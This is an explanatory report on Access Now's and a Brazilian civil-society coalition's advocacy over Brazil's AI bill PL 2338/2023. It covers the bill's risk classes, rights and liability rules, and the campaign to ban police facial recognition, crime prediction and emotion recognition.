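# Access Now's advocacy on Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

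## The bill, Access Now and the Brazilian coalition

PL 2338/2023 is a bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) that would set general rules for artificial intelligence in Brazil. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023. The Senate passed a revised text on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, has pressed Congress to strengthen the bill and to ban police use of facial recognition. It has done so in its own publications and in letters written with Coalizão Direitos na Rede (Rights in Network Coalition, or "the coalition"), a network of more than 50 Brazilian civil-society and academic organisations.

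Access Now began in 2009 as an emergency team of technologists who helped people in Iran get back online during that year's election. It now has more than 130 team members on five continents and registered offices in Belgium, Costa Rica and the United States. It runs a 24-hour security helpline for activists and journalists, makes grants to small organisations, and hosts RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. Foundations, development agencies, companies and individuals fund it. Its advocacy arm, which lobbies and petitions decision-makers and builds partnerships with local groups, handles its work on the Brazilian bill. Access Now has a team for Latin America and the Caribbean but lists no Brazilian city among those where it has a presence.

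### Where the bill came from

By early 2022 the Senate had three AI bills before it, PL 5.051/2019, PL 21/2020 and PL 872/2021, all consisting mainly of principles and guidelines. Only PL 21/2020 had passed a house of Congress; the Chamber approved it in September 2021 under an urgency procedure. According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, that bill treated regulation as the exception and left each sector's regulator to deal with AI in its own field. It put no specific obligations or sanctions on companies, and the Chamber held no public hearings on it. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), who wrote the coalition's technical note on PL 2338/2023, also objected to PL 21/2020's liability rule, under which a person harmed by an AI system would have had to prove that someone was at fault, even where the developers could not fully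 explain the system's behaviour.

On 17 February 2022 Pacheco, at the suggestion of Senator Eduardo Gomes, created a Commission of Jurists to draft a single new text in place of the three. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the 18-member Commission, and the legal scholar Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member responsible for the report. The Commission heard more than seventy experts and received 102 written submissions, according to the justification for the bill in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023). It also had Senate staff study AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries.

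The Commission delivered its report and draft on 6 December 2022. Pacheco then introduced the draft under his own name as PL 2338/2023. AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), an English translation in an online archive of AI legislation, dates the proposal to 3 May 2023.

### How the bill works

The May 2023 text, on which the later drafts are based, gives rights to anyone affected by an AI system, whatever its level of risk, and adds duties for providers and operators as the risk rises. In *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, Mendes and Kira (2023) see these rights as the main difference from the European Union's AI Act, which also sorts systems by risk.

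Under the bill, a person applying for a bank loan has a right to know beforehand if an AI system is involved. If the bank turns her down because of an automated credit score, she can ask for an explanation of the decision, including the data and criteria behind it. The explanation must be free and arrive within fifteen days, extendable once. Because the decision significantly affects her interests, she can also contest it and ask for a human to review it. The operator can avoid human review only by proving it impossible, and must then offer another effective way to re-examine the case. A human must make the final decision when the outcome could be irreversible or endanger someone's life. Rights to non-discrimination and privacy apply throughout.

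The provider classifies its own system before putting it on the market, and the oversight authority can overrule the classification. The top category, excessive risk, covers prohibited uses. The original list is short:

- subliminal techniques that lead people to act against their own health or safety, or against the foundations of the law;
- systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of particular groups, such as children or people with disabilities, to the same end;
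- social scoring by public authorities for access to goods, services and public policies, when it is "illegitimate or disproportionate".

The same part of the bill sets conditions on real-time remote biometric identification systems instead of banning them. These systems identify people at a distance as they pass, for example by matching live camera images of faces to a watchlist. Police could use them continuously in public spaces only if Congress first passed a specific federal law and a judge authorised the use in connection with an individual criminal case. The use would also have to concern a crime with a maximum sentence above two years, a search for victims or missing people, or a crime in progress. According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, which calls the result a moratorium, the Commission of Jurists discussed a complete ban but left it out.

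High-risk uses are legal but carry extra duties. The bill lists fourteen, among them hiring, credit scoring, access to essential services, medical diagnosis, border control and biometric identification. The list also includes, and so permits, two kinds of system that matter a great deal in the later dispute: those that estimate whether a person will commit a crime or reoffend, and those that search large datasets for hidden patterns of crime.

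Anyone who supplies or operates a high-risk system must document it, log its operation, test it, correct biased data and ensure that human supervisors can override or stop it. The system also needs an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of how it may affect fundamental rights and how its makers and users will reduce the harm. The assessment proceeds through preparation, risk identification, mitigation and monitoring, and continues for as long as the system is in use. Its conclusions are public, except for trade secrets. Public bodies must also hold a consultation and a public hearing before using a high-risk system, and must stop using it if they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks identified in the assessment.

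Liability also depends on the system's risk level. Under the bill, providers and operators of high-risk or prohibited systems must pay for the damage they cause even if they were not at fault, each according to its share in the harm. For other systems, the bill presumes fault, and the provider or operator has to disprove it.

Under the 2023 text, the executive branch would choose the authority that enforces these rules. The version the Senate passed in 2024 makes the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, the coordinator of AI oversight. Penalties in the original bill include warnings and fines of up to R$50 million per infringement, with a company's fine limited to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil. The authority could also suspend a system or ban the use of particular databases. For a prohibited system, it would have to impose at least a fine, and a company would also face suspension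 of its activities.

### The route through Congress

On 16 August 2023 the Senate set up a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, to examine PL 2338/2023 together with its other AI bills. Gomes became the committee's rapporteur, the legislator who writes its report and can propose a full replacement draft, called a substitute text. The bill's structure came under serious threat in December 2023, when Senator Marcos Pontes presented a rival version without the chapters on rights and governance and without algorithmic impact assessments. Mendes and Kira called it a setback. Mendes had helped to write the draft she was defending, but the deleted parts were central to the bill. Gomes produced his own drafts during 2024, and the full Senate approved the last of them in December.

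The bill then went to the Chamber, where a special committee on AI took it up, with Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. If the Chamber amends the text, the bill goes back to the Senate, which decides on the changes. The president then signs the bill or vetoes all or part of it, and Congress can override a veto.

In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* reported that Ribeiro was still writing his report and that Motta wanted to reach an understanding with the Senate first. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported the same. The following month Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would take place after that year's elections. On 1 October 2026 the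 bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

### The coalition's work up to the end of 2023

The coalition predates the AI debate, having formed in July 2016, according to Idec, a consumer-protection institute and founding member. It has no hierarchy among its members. Its founding text, Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Rights in Network Coalition's Declaration*, included among its grievances a decree on sharing federal databases that made no provision for citizens' privacy. Members later took part in the debates over Brazil's data protection law, as some had earlier over the Marco Civil da Internet, the country's framework law on internet rights. In February 2023, when it had 52 members, the coalition cited both laws in a letter to the justice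 minister (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2023).

Its first intervention on the future PL 2338/2023 was Coalizão Direitos na Rede's open letter *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, dated 23 February 2022, six days after Pacheco created the Commission of Jurists. The signatories welcomed the Commission but objected that it had no Black or Indigenous jurists and took no account of regional representation. They argued that AI can reinforce discrimination by race, gender and class, so the people most exposed to it should help design the law. They also thought that questions such as algorithmic opacity required computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists as well as lawyers. They asked Pacheco to appoint more members, and the Commission to set up thematic groups and hold public hearings with gender and racial parity.

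The Commission held hearings, though it is hard to know how much the letter influenced that decision. The coalition got little of what it wanted on membership. In its technical note of August 2023, it still criticized the Commission for lacking racial diversity and regional representation.

By the time of the second letter, dated 14 April 2023, the jurists' draft had gone four months without a senator introducing it as a bill. Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked the Senate to introduce it and to make it the basis of the debate in place of PL 21/2020, which the coalition dismissed as "a mere letter of principles". The coalition conceded that the draft needed improvement, but said it combined risk management with enforceable rights and did not simply import foreign rules. Pacheco introduced the draft nineteen days later. He does not mention the letter in his justification, and he may well have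 needed no prompting, since he had created the Commission himself. Access Now is not among the 18 other organisations and 39 individuals that signed the letter with the coalition.

The coalition issued a letter of support for the bill in June 2023, followed in August by a technical note of more than fifty pages that sets proposed amendments beside the original articles. The note's three authors worked at LAPIN, a public-policy and internet laboratory that belongs to the coalition, and another member, Me Representa, reviewed the text. The note has no list of signatories. It quotes a 2021 open letter by Access Now against biometric surveillance, but Access Now is not one of its authors.

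Azevedo and colleagues call the bill an undeniable advance but want it to go much further. Their most far-reaching proposal is to expand the list of prohibited uses to include biometric identification in policing, both live and on recorded images, along with predictive policing, emotion recognition and lethal autonomous weapons. They argue that labelling a policing practice high-risk ends up endorsing what the label is supposed to restrain, so the two crime-prediction entries should move from the high-risk list to the prohibited one.

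Much of the rest of the note concerns access to information about AI systems. As drafted, the bill's right to information applies before a person contracts or uses a system, which could exclude people who do neither, such as those scanned by a street camera or scored by a bank. The note would extend the right to anyone who interacts with a system or whose personal data the system processes. Public bodies would have to publish the supplier, price, risks and energy use of each system they run, and every provider and operator would have to disclose environmental impact. The oversight authority would gain the power to audit systems despite trade secrets, order outside audits and accredit research institutions for access to audit data.

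For that to work, the authority has to be independent, and the authors want its financial and decision-making autonomy written into the law. They do not object to giving the job to the ANPD, provided it receives the necessary powers, money and staff. On generative AI, which the 2023 text does not treat separately, they ask for regulators and research centres to have access to training data. They also suggest that lawmakers consider compulsory watermarks, though they admit that people can get around them.

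The liability chapter worried them because, although presuming fault helps victims, it keeps fault as the general rule and limits strict liability to the high-risk and prohibited categories. If each company is liable only for its own share of the damage, a victim may also have to trace responsibility through a long supply chain before recovering anything.

### Access Now's place in the coalition

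Access Now is listed among the signatories of the February 2022 letter, which describes them in its opening sentence as members of the coalition. Although the letter puts the coalition's membership at 51 and lists 55 signatories besides the coalition itself, reports from July 2024 also describe Access Now as a member. The coalition wrote to the Senate about the bill that month, and Access Now published its own report on regulating AI by risk the same year.

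Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA, contribuições sobre o rol de direitos* (2025), a letter of 7 August 2025 to the Chamber's special committee, lists all 53 member organisations, and Access Now is no longer among them. This suggests that it left the coalition between July 2024 and August 2025, though the letter gives neither a date nor a reason. The coalition's statements to the Chamber since then therefore represent Access Now's position only where Access Now has signed them or said the same.

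## Access Now's own analysis: why sorting AI by risk is not enough

Access Now's most detailed analysis of the bill in its own name is a chapter of *Regulatory Mapping on Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* (2024), a survey of AI policy in eight countries. Franco Giandana Gigena, one of the organisation's policy analysts for the region, wrote the report with the help of six colleagues. Law firms did the research without charge, with Mattos Filho covering Brazil. TrustLaw, a Thomson Reuters Foundation network, connected the firms with Access Now. Paula Guedes and Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy Brasil, a data protection research organisation, contributed to the recommendations. Bioni had also contributed to the Commission of Jurists' draft of the bill. Access Now takes responsibility for the content, so the report represents its position and not necessarily that of the outside contributors.

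Access Now published the Spanish original, Giandana Gigena's *Radiografía normativa*, in February 2024. The English edition followed in July but covers policy only up to 1 December 2023. All its comments on PL 2338/2023 therefore concern the text Pacheco introduced in May 2023, not the drafts senators were debating when the English edition appeared. The chapter on the European Union, which the Brazilian chapter refers to for much of its reasoning, quotes the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, not the version that became law in 2024.

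### The problem with principles and self-regulation

Giandana Gigena first examines four earlier Brazilian bills (PL 5.691/2019, PL 5.051/2019, PL 21/2020 and PL 872/2021) and finds that they contain mostly principles, with little to enforce them. PL 5.691/2019 would require AI to meet ethical standards but does not define them. PL 5.051/2019 would open automated decisions to audit without naming an auditor or any criteria. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL, 2022) had raised a similar concern in comments to the Senate, calling the bills then under discussion insufficiently precise.

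Access Now also worried that PL 21/2020 encourages companies to write codes of conduct, which would count towards showing that they comply with the law. In its view, this leaves the protection of fundamental rights to the companies that the law is supposed to bind. The bill is also weak because it requires security measures only where they are economically feasible, so a company could avoid them by citing cost. And it lets trade secrecy limit what people learn about a system, although Giandana Gigena argues that no economic right should rank above a fundamental one.

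He accepts self-regulation through codes of conduct if the codes comply with human rights law and add to the legal requirements instead of replacing them. He takes a similar view of voluntary ethics guidelines, of which he counts more than 170 worldwide. With so many, it is hard to know which standard applies, whereas human rights law already imposes legal obligations.

### The objection to balancing rights against risks

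Giandana Gigena views PL 2338/2023 much more favorably. He calls it the most comprehensive of the Brazilian proposals and expects it to be the starting point for later debate. His main criticism is that it sorts AI systems by risk.

He argues that human rights law requires authorities to respect rights whatever the level of danger. A risk-based law depends instead on how dangerous a system is and which safeguards would make it acceptable. Lawmakers then start to trade protection against other aims, such as innovation. He also thinks no safeguard would be enough for some systems. His examples are remote biometric identification, automated gender "detection" and the prediction of behaviour, which he considers incompatible with fundamental rights.

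Much of this argument comes from an earlier dispute in Europe. While the European Commission was preparing the AI Act, three of Access Now's policy staff, Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé (2021), objected to its risk-based approach in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*. They accept that a company can sensibly assess risks to its own operations, but argue that it should not weigh its interests against other people's rights, especially since a company that wants to sell a product has a reason to play down the danger.

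Hidvegi and colleagues also point out that systems that look harmless can do serious damage. Automated gender recognition is widespread and usually considered trivial, but it systematically discriminates against trans and gender non-conforming people. If regulators put such a system in a low-risk class, it doesn't get proper oversight. They therefore want a human rights impact assessment for every use of AI, public or private. The burden would be on the developer to show that the system does not violate rights.

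The danger of balancing is clearest in an Argentine bill that Giandana Gigena also examines. It would let operators keep using even a system with an "unacceptable" risk if they took suitable measures, and it calls for balancing where its own provisions conflict with fundamental rights. He calls this "relativism". The Brazilian bill is stricter, since it prohibits excessive-risk systems outright, but he objects that lawmakers can write exceptions so abstract that a prohibition no longer means much.

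He refers readers to his analysis of the EU proposal for details. That proposal would ban subliminal techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. Access Now wanted to delete that condition, arguing that influencing people without their awareness violates freedom of thought even if nobody is hurt. The Brazilian ban has a similar weakness because it also depends on what the techniques lead people to do. Access Now would also have banned social scoring in general, while the Brazilian text bans only some scoring by public authorities.

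Definitions can also create gaps. The EU proposal defined emotion recognition as a use of biometric data, meaning data that can identify a particular person. Heart rate data normally cannot identify someone, so a system said to read emotions from it could fall outside the rules. Access Now proposed a definition covering any physical, physiological or behavioural data.

The EU proposal's exceptions for live biometric identification by police draw the same criticism. Access Now and other organisations told the Council of the EU in November 2023 that partial bans can legitimise surveillance. But Giandana Gigena applies this criticism to Brazil rather quickly. He describes the prohibited uses in the two texts as the same and does not discuss the Brazilian bill's requirement that Congress first pass a specific federal law.

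### Courts, migration, impact assessments and liability

Giandana Gigena singles out the justice system among the uses that the bill classes as high-risk. He wants humans always to be involved, to protect due process and the presumption of innocence. In his chapter on Chile, he argues that courts should use these systems only where automation is reasonable, which excludes criminal cases that could end in a loss of liberty. He also warns that systems for managing migration could harm migrants, particularly those without legal status. He thinks biometric identification should be used only in private or restricted places and with adequate safeguards.

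Access Now offered replacement wording for the EU's prohibitions, but the Brazilian chapter contains no redrafted articles. The coalition's technical note had already gone further by proposing a ban on crime prediction.

The bill's section on algorithmic impact assessments impressed him most. He recommends that readers study its step-by-step method, which he considers unusual in Latin America and internationally. Under the bill, assessors must work independently and have technical, scientific and legal expertise, and the authority can decide when a provider has to bring in an outside team. In his general recommendations, he goes further than the bill. He recommends impact studies before and during the use of any AI system, while the bill requires the full assessment only for high-risk ones. He also wants broad public participation, including people whose views authorities seldom hear.

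Giandana Gigena describes the bill's liability rules without objecting to them. This is surprising given his argument, since under those rules how easily a victim can win compensation depends on the system's risk class. The coalition's note was more critical of them.

He also recommends a public register of high-risk systems, kept up to date while they are in use, and an enforcement structure that "has teeth" and includes civil society, companies and academics. He says regulators should judge each system in its local setting, because a system that is harmless in one country may do harm in another with deeper inequality or a history of discrimination.

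### Conditions for regulatory sandboxes

The bill allows regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which companies test new systems under relaxed rules. The oversight authority would set the procedure for approving trials, and participants would remain liable for harm to third parties. In response to questions from Access Now, UNESCO supported such trials and cited one on generative AI led by the ANPD.

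Access Now supports them too, as long as they remain subject to existing law and do not become places for dangerous experiments. It wants data protection authorities to supervise them constantly. It also wants the public to be able to see every application, including rejected ones, and find out what participants are developing.

Access Now's biggest concern is the reuse of personal data. The EU proposal would have let developers in a sandbox use data that others had collected for different purposes, including to build systems for preventing and investigating crime. Access Now asked the EU to remove that permission for crime-related systems because it considers them perhaps the riskiest use of AI. Giandana Gigena does not say whether the Brazilian bill would allow this, and asks in general terms for adequate supervision.

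### Data Privacy Brasil's defence of risk regulation

Two of the people who helped with Access Now's recommendations had recently defended risk-based regulation. In *Key Themes in AI Regulation*, Bioni, Garrote and Guedes (2023) argue that AI is used in too many sectors and contexts for one uniform set of duties, so the law should impose heavier duties where the danger is greater. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants, for example, would have more duties than one that uses it to filter spam. This would also avoid burdening harmless products and leave room for innovation. CGI.br, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, makes a similar case in a public note on the bill, with particular concern for small companies and research institutions.

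Risk-based laws range from strict state control to self-regulation, and some leave the decisions to technical experts, so Bioni and colleagues do not claim that all of them protect rights. They prefer the approach of Brazil's environmental law, where impact studies can involve public hearings and civil society sits on official councils. They think PL 2338/2023 moves in this direction but needs stronger provisions on participation. They also regret that its impact assessments do not expressly cover collective rights, such as the rights to work and to a healthy environment.

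They admit that combining risk and rights is difficult. They answer mainly that the bill sets out people's rights separately and applies some of them at every level of risk. Mendes and Kira also call the bill rights-based. They describe the rights to contest a decision and to have a human intervene as a form of due process, and see the liability rules as part of the same approach.

This answers much of Access Now's criticism. Hidvegi and colleagues take the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as their model because it gives people rights regardless of risk and uses risk assessment only in particular places. They also quote the EU's data protection authorities, who accepted risk as a way to scale compliance but not as an alternative to rights. PL 2338/2023 has a similar structure. Giandana Gigena lists the bill's rights but then repeats the criticism of the EU proposal without considering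 how much difference those rights make.

Two of Access Now's objections are still valid. A right to an explanation or human review does not help if the system should not be in use at all. And when only high-risk systems need a full impact assessment, much depends on how the provider classifies its own system. The authority can correct a wrong classification, but only if it discovers the mistake. Assessing every system would solve this problem, but it would create much of the burden that Data Privacy Brasil wants to avoid.

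Access Now's own proposals leave some room for sorting by risk. After a human rights impact assessment, Hidvegi and colleagues would let a risk assessment help determine the consequences. Both they and Giandana Gigena warn against a simple division into high and low risk, but his transparency requirements apply specifically to high-risk systems. So the disagreement is mostly about which uses to prohibit and which systems to assess.

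Risk-based laws have become the usual model. Leufer and Hidvegi (2024), in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, warned that the EU's influence would probably spread its approach to other countries. Deslandes (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, reported that Latin America was following the EU model. If Access Now had insisted on a law without risk classes, it would have had to oppose the most protective bill available in Brazil.

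### How the analysis fits with the July 2024 letter

In the month the English edition appeared, Access Now and Data Privacy Brasil both signed Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Open Letter* (2024) on the bill, and Guedes signed it as an individual. The *Open Letter* is noticeably warmer in tone than Giandana Gigena, who calls the risk-based approach "erroneous" and contrary to the system of human rights. It describes PL 2338/2023 as focusing on "risks and rights", calls it "a good guide for AI regulation", and counts its compatibility with foreign laws as an advantage. It also works within the bill's risk classes by asking the Senate to move certain uses from one class to another.

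The report and the letter were published in the same month, but they concern different drafts and had different purposes. The report assesses the May 2023 text against what Access Now thinks a law should guarantee. The letter was a joint attempt to influence a vote on a later draft, and it had to be worded so that dozens of organisations could sign it. The signatories also made their support conditional on a list of changes. Access Now presented the letter on its website as a call for "necessary improvements".

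The organisation had taken a similar position in Europe. Fanny Hidvegi, then its policy and advocacy director, said in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now* that the AI Act's risk-based approach fell short of its original expectations but still included "very important safeguards". Access Now pressed the EU to amend the proposal, as it later did with the Brazilian bill.

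The two Brazilian documents are therefore compatible if Access Now objects to using risk classes in place of rights and prohibitions. The report's rejection of the whole approach, taken literally, would be hard to reconcile with the letter. But the 2021 article and the report's own use of a high-risk category both support the milder reading. Access Now could then support the bill's general structure while still insisting that uses it considers incompatible with human rights be banned, not just subject to safeguards.

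## The demand to ban facial recognition and crime prediction

Access Now signed Coalizão Direitos na Rede's July 2024 letter, which made seven demands, two of them about AI in policing. In demand 3, the signatories asked senators to delete every exception to the bill's ban on real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. Failing that, they wanted a moratorium on police use of the exceptions until Congress passed a federal law setting the purposes of use and guaranteeing at least the safeguards that apply to high-risk systems.

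Demand 5 would move four uses from the high-risk list to the prohibited list: crime profiling, which searches large datasets for patterns and behavioural profiles; software that assesses the credibility of evidence; predictive policing, which forecasts offences from profiles of individuals; and emotion recognition.

The signatories object to facial recognition partly because it leads police to the wrong people. They would object to an accurate system too, because they believe constant and indiscriminate surveillance restricts freedom of expression and assembly and reverses the presumption of innocence. They add that Brazil has no data protection law for public security.

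### Evidence on mistakes, cost and race

The letter mentions three mistaken identifications: a man imprisoned in Sergipe, a young man treated aggressively in Salvador and a woman arrested in Rio de Janeiro. The Sergipe case is the easiest to trace. Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge* reports that police detained the man at a stadium in April 2024. *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, Coalizão Direitos na Rede's August 2025 paper on the bill's risk classes, cites a report by the news site g1 whose headline also describes him as detained. The English letter's word, "imprisonment", is probably too strong. In a submission to the Senate in May 2024, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and five other groups reported that Sergipe stopped using its system after the mistaken arrest.

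The other two cases are harder to identify. The May submission describes police violently stopping a mother and son in Bahia, whose capital is Salvador, and this may be the Salvador case. For the Rio case, the coalition later described police taking a public servant to a station during a conference on racial equality, but it is unclear whether this is the woman in the letter.

Further cases appear in Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025), a statement the coalition issued jointly with a campaign against facial recognition. In April 2025, cameras at a health centre in São Paulo mistook an 80-year-old man for a wanted rapist, and police held him for ten hours. In Sergipe, a system misidentified a woman twice at the same event, and she urinated in fear when police stopped her. The statement dates this to 2024, but the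 coalition's August 2025 paper cites a November 2023 news report of what seems to be the same incident.

These cases show how much harm one false match can do, but not how often false matches happen. Calculating that would require knowing how many faces the cameras scanned, how many alerts they produced and how many of those were correct.

The estimate of 440,000 reais per arrest is weaker evidence. The signatories credit it only to "a recent study", so a reader can't tell which state or period it covers, or whether it includes the cost of installation. Installation matters because a new system's cost per arrest falls as arrests accumulate. The coalition's other figures have clearer sources. O Panóptico, a project that monitors facial recognition, studied Bahia's system in 2023 and calculated that the money spent on it could have bought 1,500 ambulances. Transparência Brasil puts Bahia's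 spending at 600 million reais since 2019.

*Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, Nunes's presentation to a Chamber hearing in September 2025, described a study of Smart Sampa, São Paulo's camera programme, which costs ten million reais a month. The study used a difference-in-differences method, which compares how outcomes change over time with and without a policy, and found no significant change in the city's crime indicators. This weakens the case for the cameras as crime prevention. A supporter could reply that their purpose is to catch fugitives, which may be worthwhile even if crime rates stay the same.

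Mendes and Kira write that 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil in 2019 were black, but they do not name the underlying study. The July letter does not use the number and says only that the technology disproportionately affects black people, and women most of all. The figure covers all these arrests, not only mistaken ones, so it could reflect who is on the watchlists and where police put the cameras, as well as faulty matching. Better software would fix only the matching.

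The coalition's August 2025 paper cites *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, on error rates. That study tested software that classifies faces by gender, a different task from matching a face to a watchlist. Nunes told deputies that studies from 2025 still found racial bias despite technical progress, but did not name the studies.

### A carnival crowd under each version of the bill

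Under Article 15 of the text that Pacheco introduced in May 2023, police could not have scanned a carnival crowd, for example, for people with outstanding arrest warrants until Congress had passed the required federal law and a judge had issued an order tied to an individual prosecution.

Even then, a general search for people with warrants was not among the three permitted purposes. Police might have obtained an order to look for one suspect in a serious crime, but searching for everyone with a warrant would hardly count as an individual prosecution. The federal law would also have had to require an official to review each match before anyone acted against the person identified.

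The draft that Gomes presented on 24 April 2024 looks stricter because it begins by prohibiting real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. But it then makes four exceptions:

- criminal inquiries and proceedings, if a judge has given prior authorisation, there is reasonable evidence against a suspect, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not a minor one;
- searches for victims and missing people, and serious, imminent threats to life or safety;
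- crimes in progress that carry a maximum sentence above two years;
- recapturing fugitives and carrying out arrest warrants and restrictive measures ordered by a court.

The exception for warrants covers facial recognition at the carnival. Police would no longer have to wait for a federal law, and although a judge would have issued each warrant, no judge would have to approve the scan itself. The exception also sets no minimum seriousness for the offence. The draft does require any use to be proportionate and strictly necessary, so a court could still decide that scanning a whole carnival goes too far. It keeps human review of matches but no longer requires it before police act, so an officer could wrongly stop someone over a false match and check only afterwards.

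The six groups behind the May submission responded to this draft on 9 May 2024. They were the coalition, the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get My Face Out of Your Sights"), the criminal-justice network Rede Justiça Criminal, the criminal-law institute IBCCRIM, the organisation Complexos and a research group at the federal public defenders' school. Access Now did not sign and was involved only as a member of the coalition and through a footnote, which cited its international campaign, Ban Biometric Surveillance, for the claim that more than 200 organisations had warned about the technology.

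The groups crossed out all four exceptions. They complained that Gomes had removed the original text's minimum guarantees by dropping the requirement for a federal law and widening the permitted uses. They argued that none of his conditions would stop the cameras from scanning everyone present, including people on no watchlist, and that this alone could discourage people from exercising their rights. They made the same case against identification that is not live, but their amendment kept the words "real time", so police could still have searched recorded footage. They were more successful on autonomous weapons. The April draft prohibited only some of them, such as those without meaningful human control. The groups wanted a complete ban, and the July draft contained one.

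By 4 July 2024 the biometric clause had moved to Article 13, VII. Coalizão Direitos na Rede and the other signatories objected that it still had exceptions and lacked specific safeguards. The exception for warrants presumably remained, since it appears in both the April draft and the version the Senate passed, so police could have used facial recognition at the carnival. Demand 3 would have stopped them. The moratorium, the signatories' fallback, would have made them wait for a federal law but accepted the listed exceptions once that law was in force. In this respect it was weaker than the original bill, which did not list warrants.

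The Senate adopted neither option. The clause is Article 13, IV, of the text senators passed in December 2024, and *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) lists its four exceptions in English. They differ little from those in the April version. Police who use the technology during a crime in progress must now inform a judge immediately, and the data protection law applies where relevant. The carnival scan is still allowed. Zanatta and Rielli work for Data Privacy Brasil, which opposed police facial recognition throughout 2024 but publicly supported passing the bill.

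### Crime prediction and emotion recognition

Campaigners had more success with crime prediction, though most of it came before the July letter. Gomes's April draft prohibited using AI to estimate whether individuals or groups will commit a crime or reoffend, based on their personality, characteristics or past behaviour. The original bill had listed this use as high-risk. The coalition's 2023 technical note had asked for such a ban, but there is no direct evidence that it caused the change.

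The April draft also replaced the original list of high-risk uses with criteria for regulators to apply later. In May, the six groups asked for most of the list back, but left out the entries on biometrics and policing because they believed those uses were now prohibited. They were partly mistaken, because the new ban covered scoring people but not searching large datasets for crime patterns. Under their proposal, such searches would have been neither banned nor listed as high-risk. By July the list was back and included crime-pattern analysis, and demand 5 targeted this entry and the two after it.

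The Senate's text of PL 2338/2023 kept three kinds of AI use as high-risk, which means they are allowed. Under Article 14, police may search datasets for patterns and behavioural profiles, and administrative authorities may assess the credibility of evidence or predict offences by profiling individuals. The article also allows biometric emotion recognition.

The permission to predict offences is hard to reconcile with the ban. Article 13 prohibits a system whose purpose is to estimate whether a person will reoffend, based on details such as his criminal record and habits. Yet Article 14 treats the prediction of a "real or potential" offence from a personal profile as a legal, high-risk use. A court might limit that permission to predictions made during an investigation, since the Article 14 entry refers to investigations by administrative authorities, but an agency that wanted to use such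 a system would argue for a broader reading.

The ban also narrowed during 2024. In April it covered any system that makes such assessments, but the Senate version covers systems "with the purpose of" making them. A supplier could therefore claim that its product had another purpose. The signatories wanted that phrase removed from the prohibitions.

The signatories' main evidence against crime prediction comes from the United States, where in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined a tool for predicting reoffending. The coalition's later paper identifies the tool as COMPAS. The signatories say its scores showed racial bias and did not match who reoffended. This is relevant to scoring individuals, but it has little bearing on software that assesses evidence, and even less on crime-pattern analysis that does not single out individuals.

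The signatories make a different case against emotion recognition, arguing that there is no scientific consensus that a face alone reveals what a person feels. They note that Microsoft stopped offering tools for this purpose, and they compare such systems to the theories of Cesare Lombroso, a nineteenth-century criminologist who thought criminals could be recognised by their physical features. If a system cannot measure what its makers say it measures, a human supervisor has no reliable result to check. The duties attached to high-risk systems are then not much help, which is a good reason to prohibit the system.

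### The dispute in the Chamber

Coalizão Direitos na Rede renewed its demands in the Chamber without Access Now, which was no longer a member by August 2025. In its paper that month, the coalition again called for a complete ban on facial recognition in public security. It argued that the Senate's exceptions would legalise much of what police already do and leave those uses in a "normative limbo". Senators had removed those uses from the prohibited category without giving them another risk class or saying which rules applied.

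The limbo comes from a change to the high-risk list. The 2023 list included biometric identification in general, but the Senate text includes biometric systems only when they are used to recognise emotions. Police scanning a carnival crowd could therefore avoid duties that an employer using software to screen job applicants would have to meet. The police would still have at least one duty, since public authorities that use biometric identification must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, according to Zanatta and Rielli.

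The coalition's wording also has a gap. It would prohibit live identification in public spaces "for public security purposes", while the Senate's ban applies to anyone not covered by an exception. Read literally, the coalition's version would no longer stop a shopping centre from scanning its customers for marketing. Deleting the exceptions, as the July 2024 letter proposed, would have avoided the gap.

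The coalition had also softened part of demand 5. It now accepted classifying crime-pattern analysis as high-risk if police anonymised the data where possible and followed data protection principles. It still wanted to ban predictions based on personal profiles. Its proposed ban on emotion recognition covered public and semi-open places, except for supervised clinical treatment with the patient's consent.

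Researchers brought deputies further evidence and several proposals. O Jacaré's *estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) reported on a study that proposed restrictions rather than a ban. The study's experts recommended that investigators obtain a judge's permission before using facial recognition results, that the law limit how long authorities keep biometric data, and that the companies running the systems be more closely controlled.

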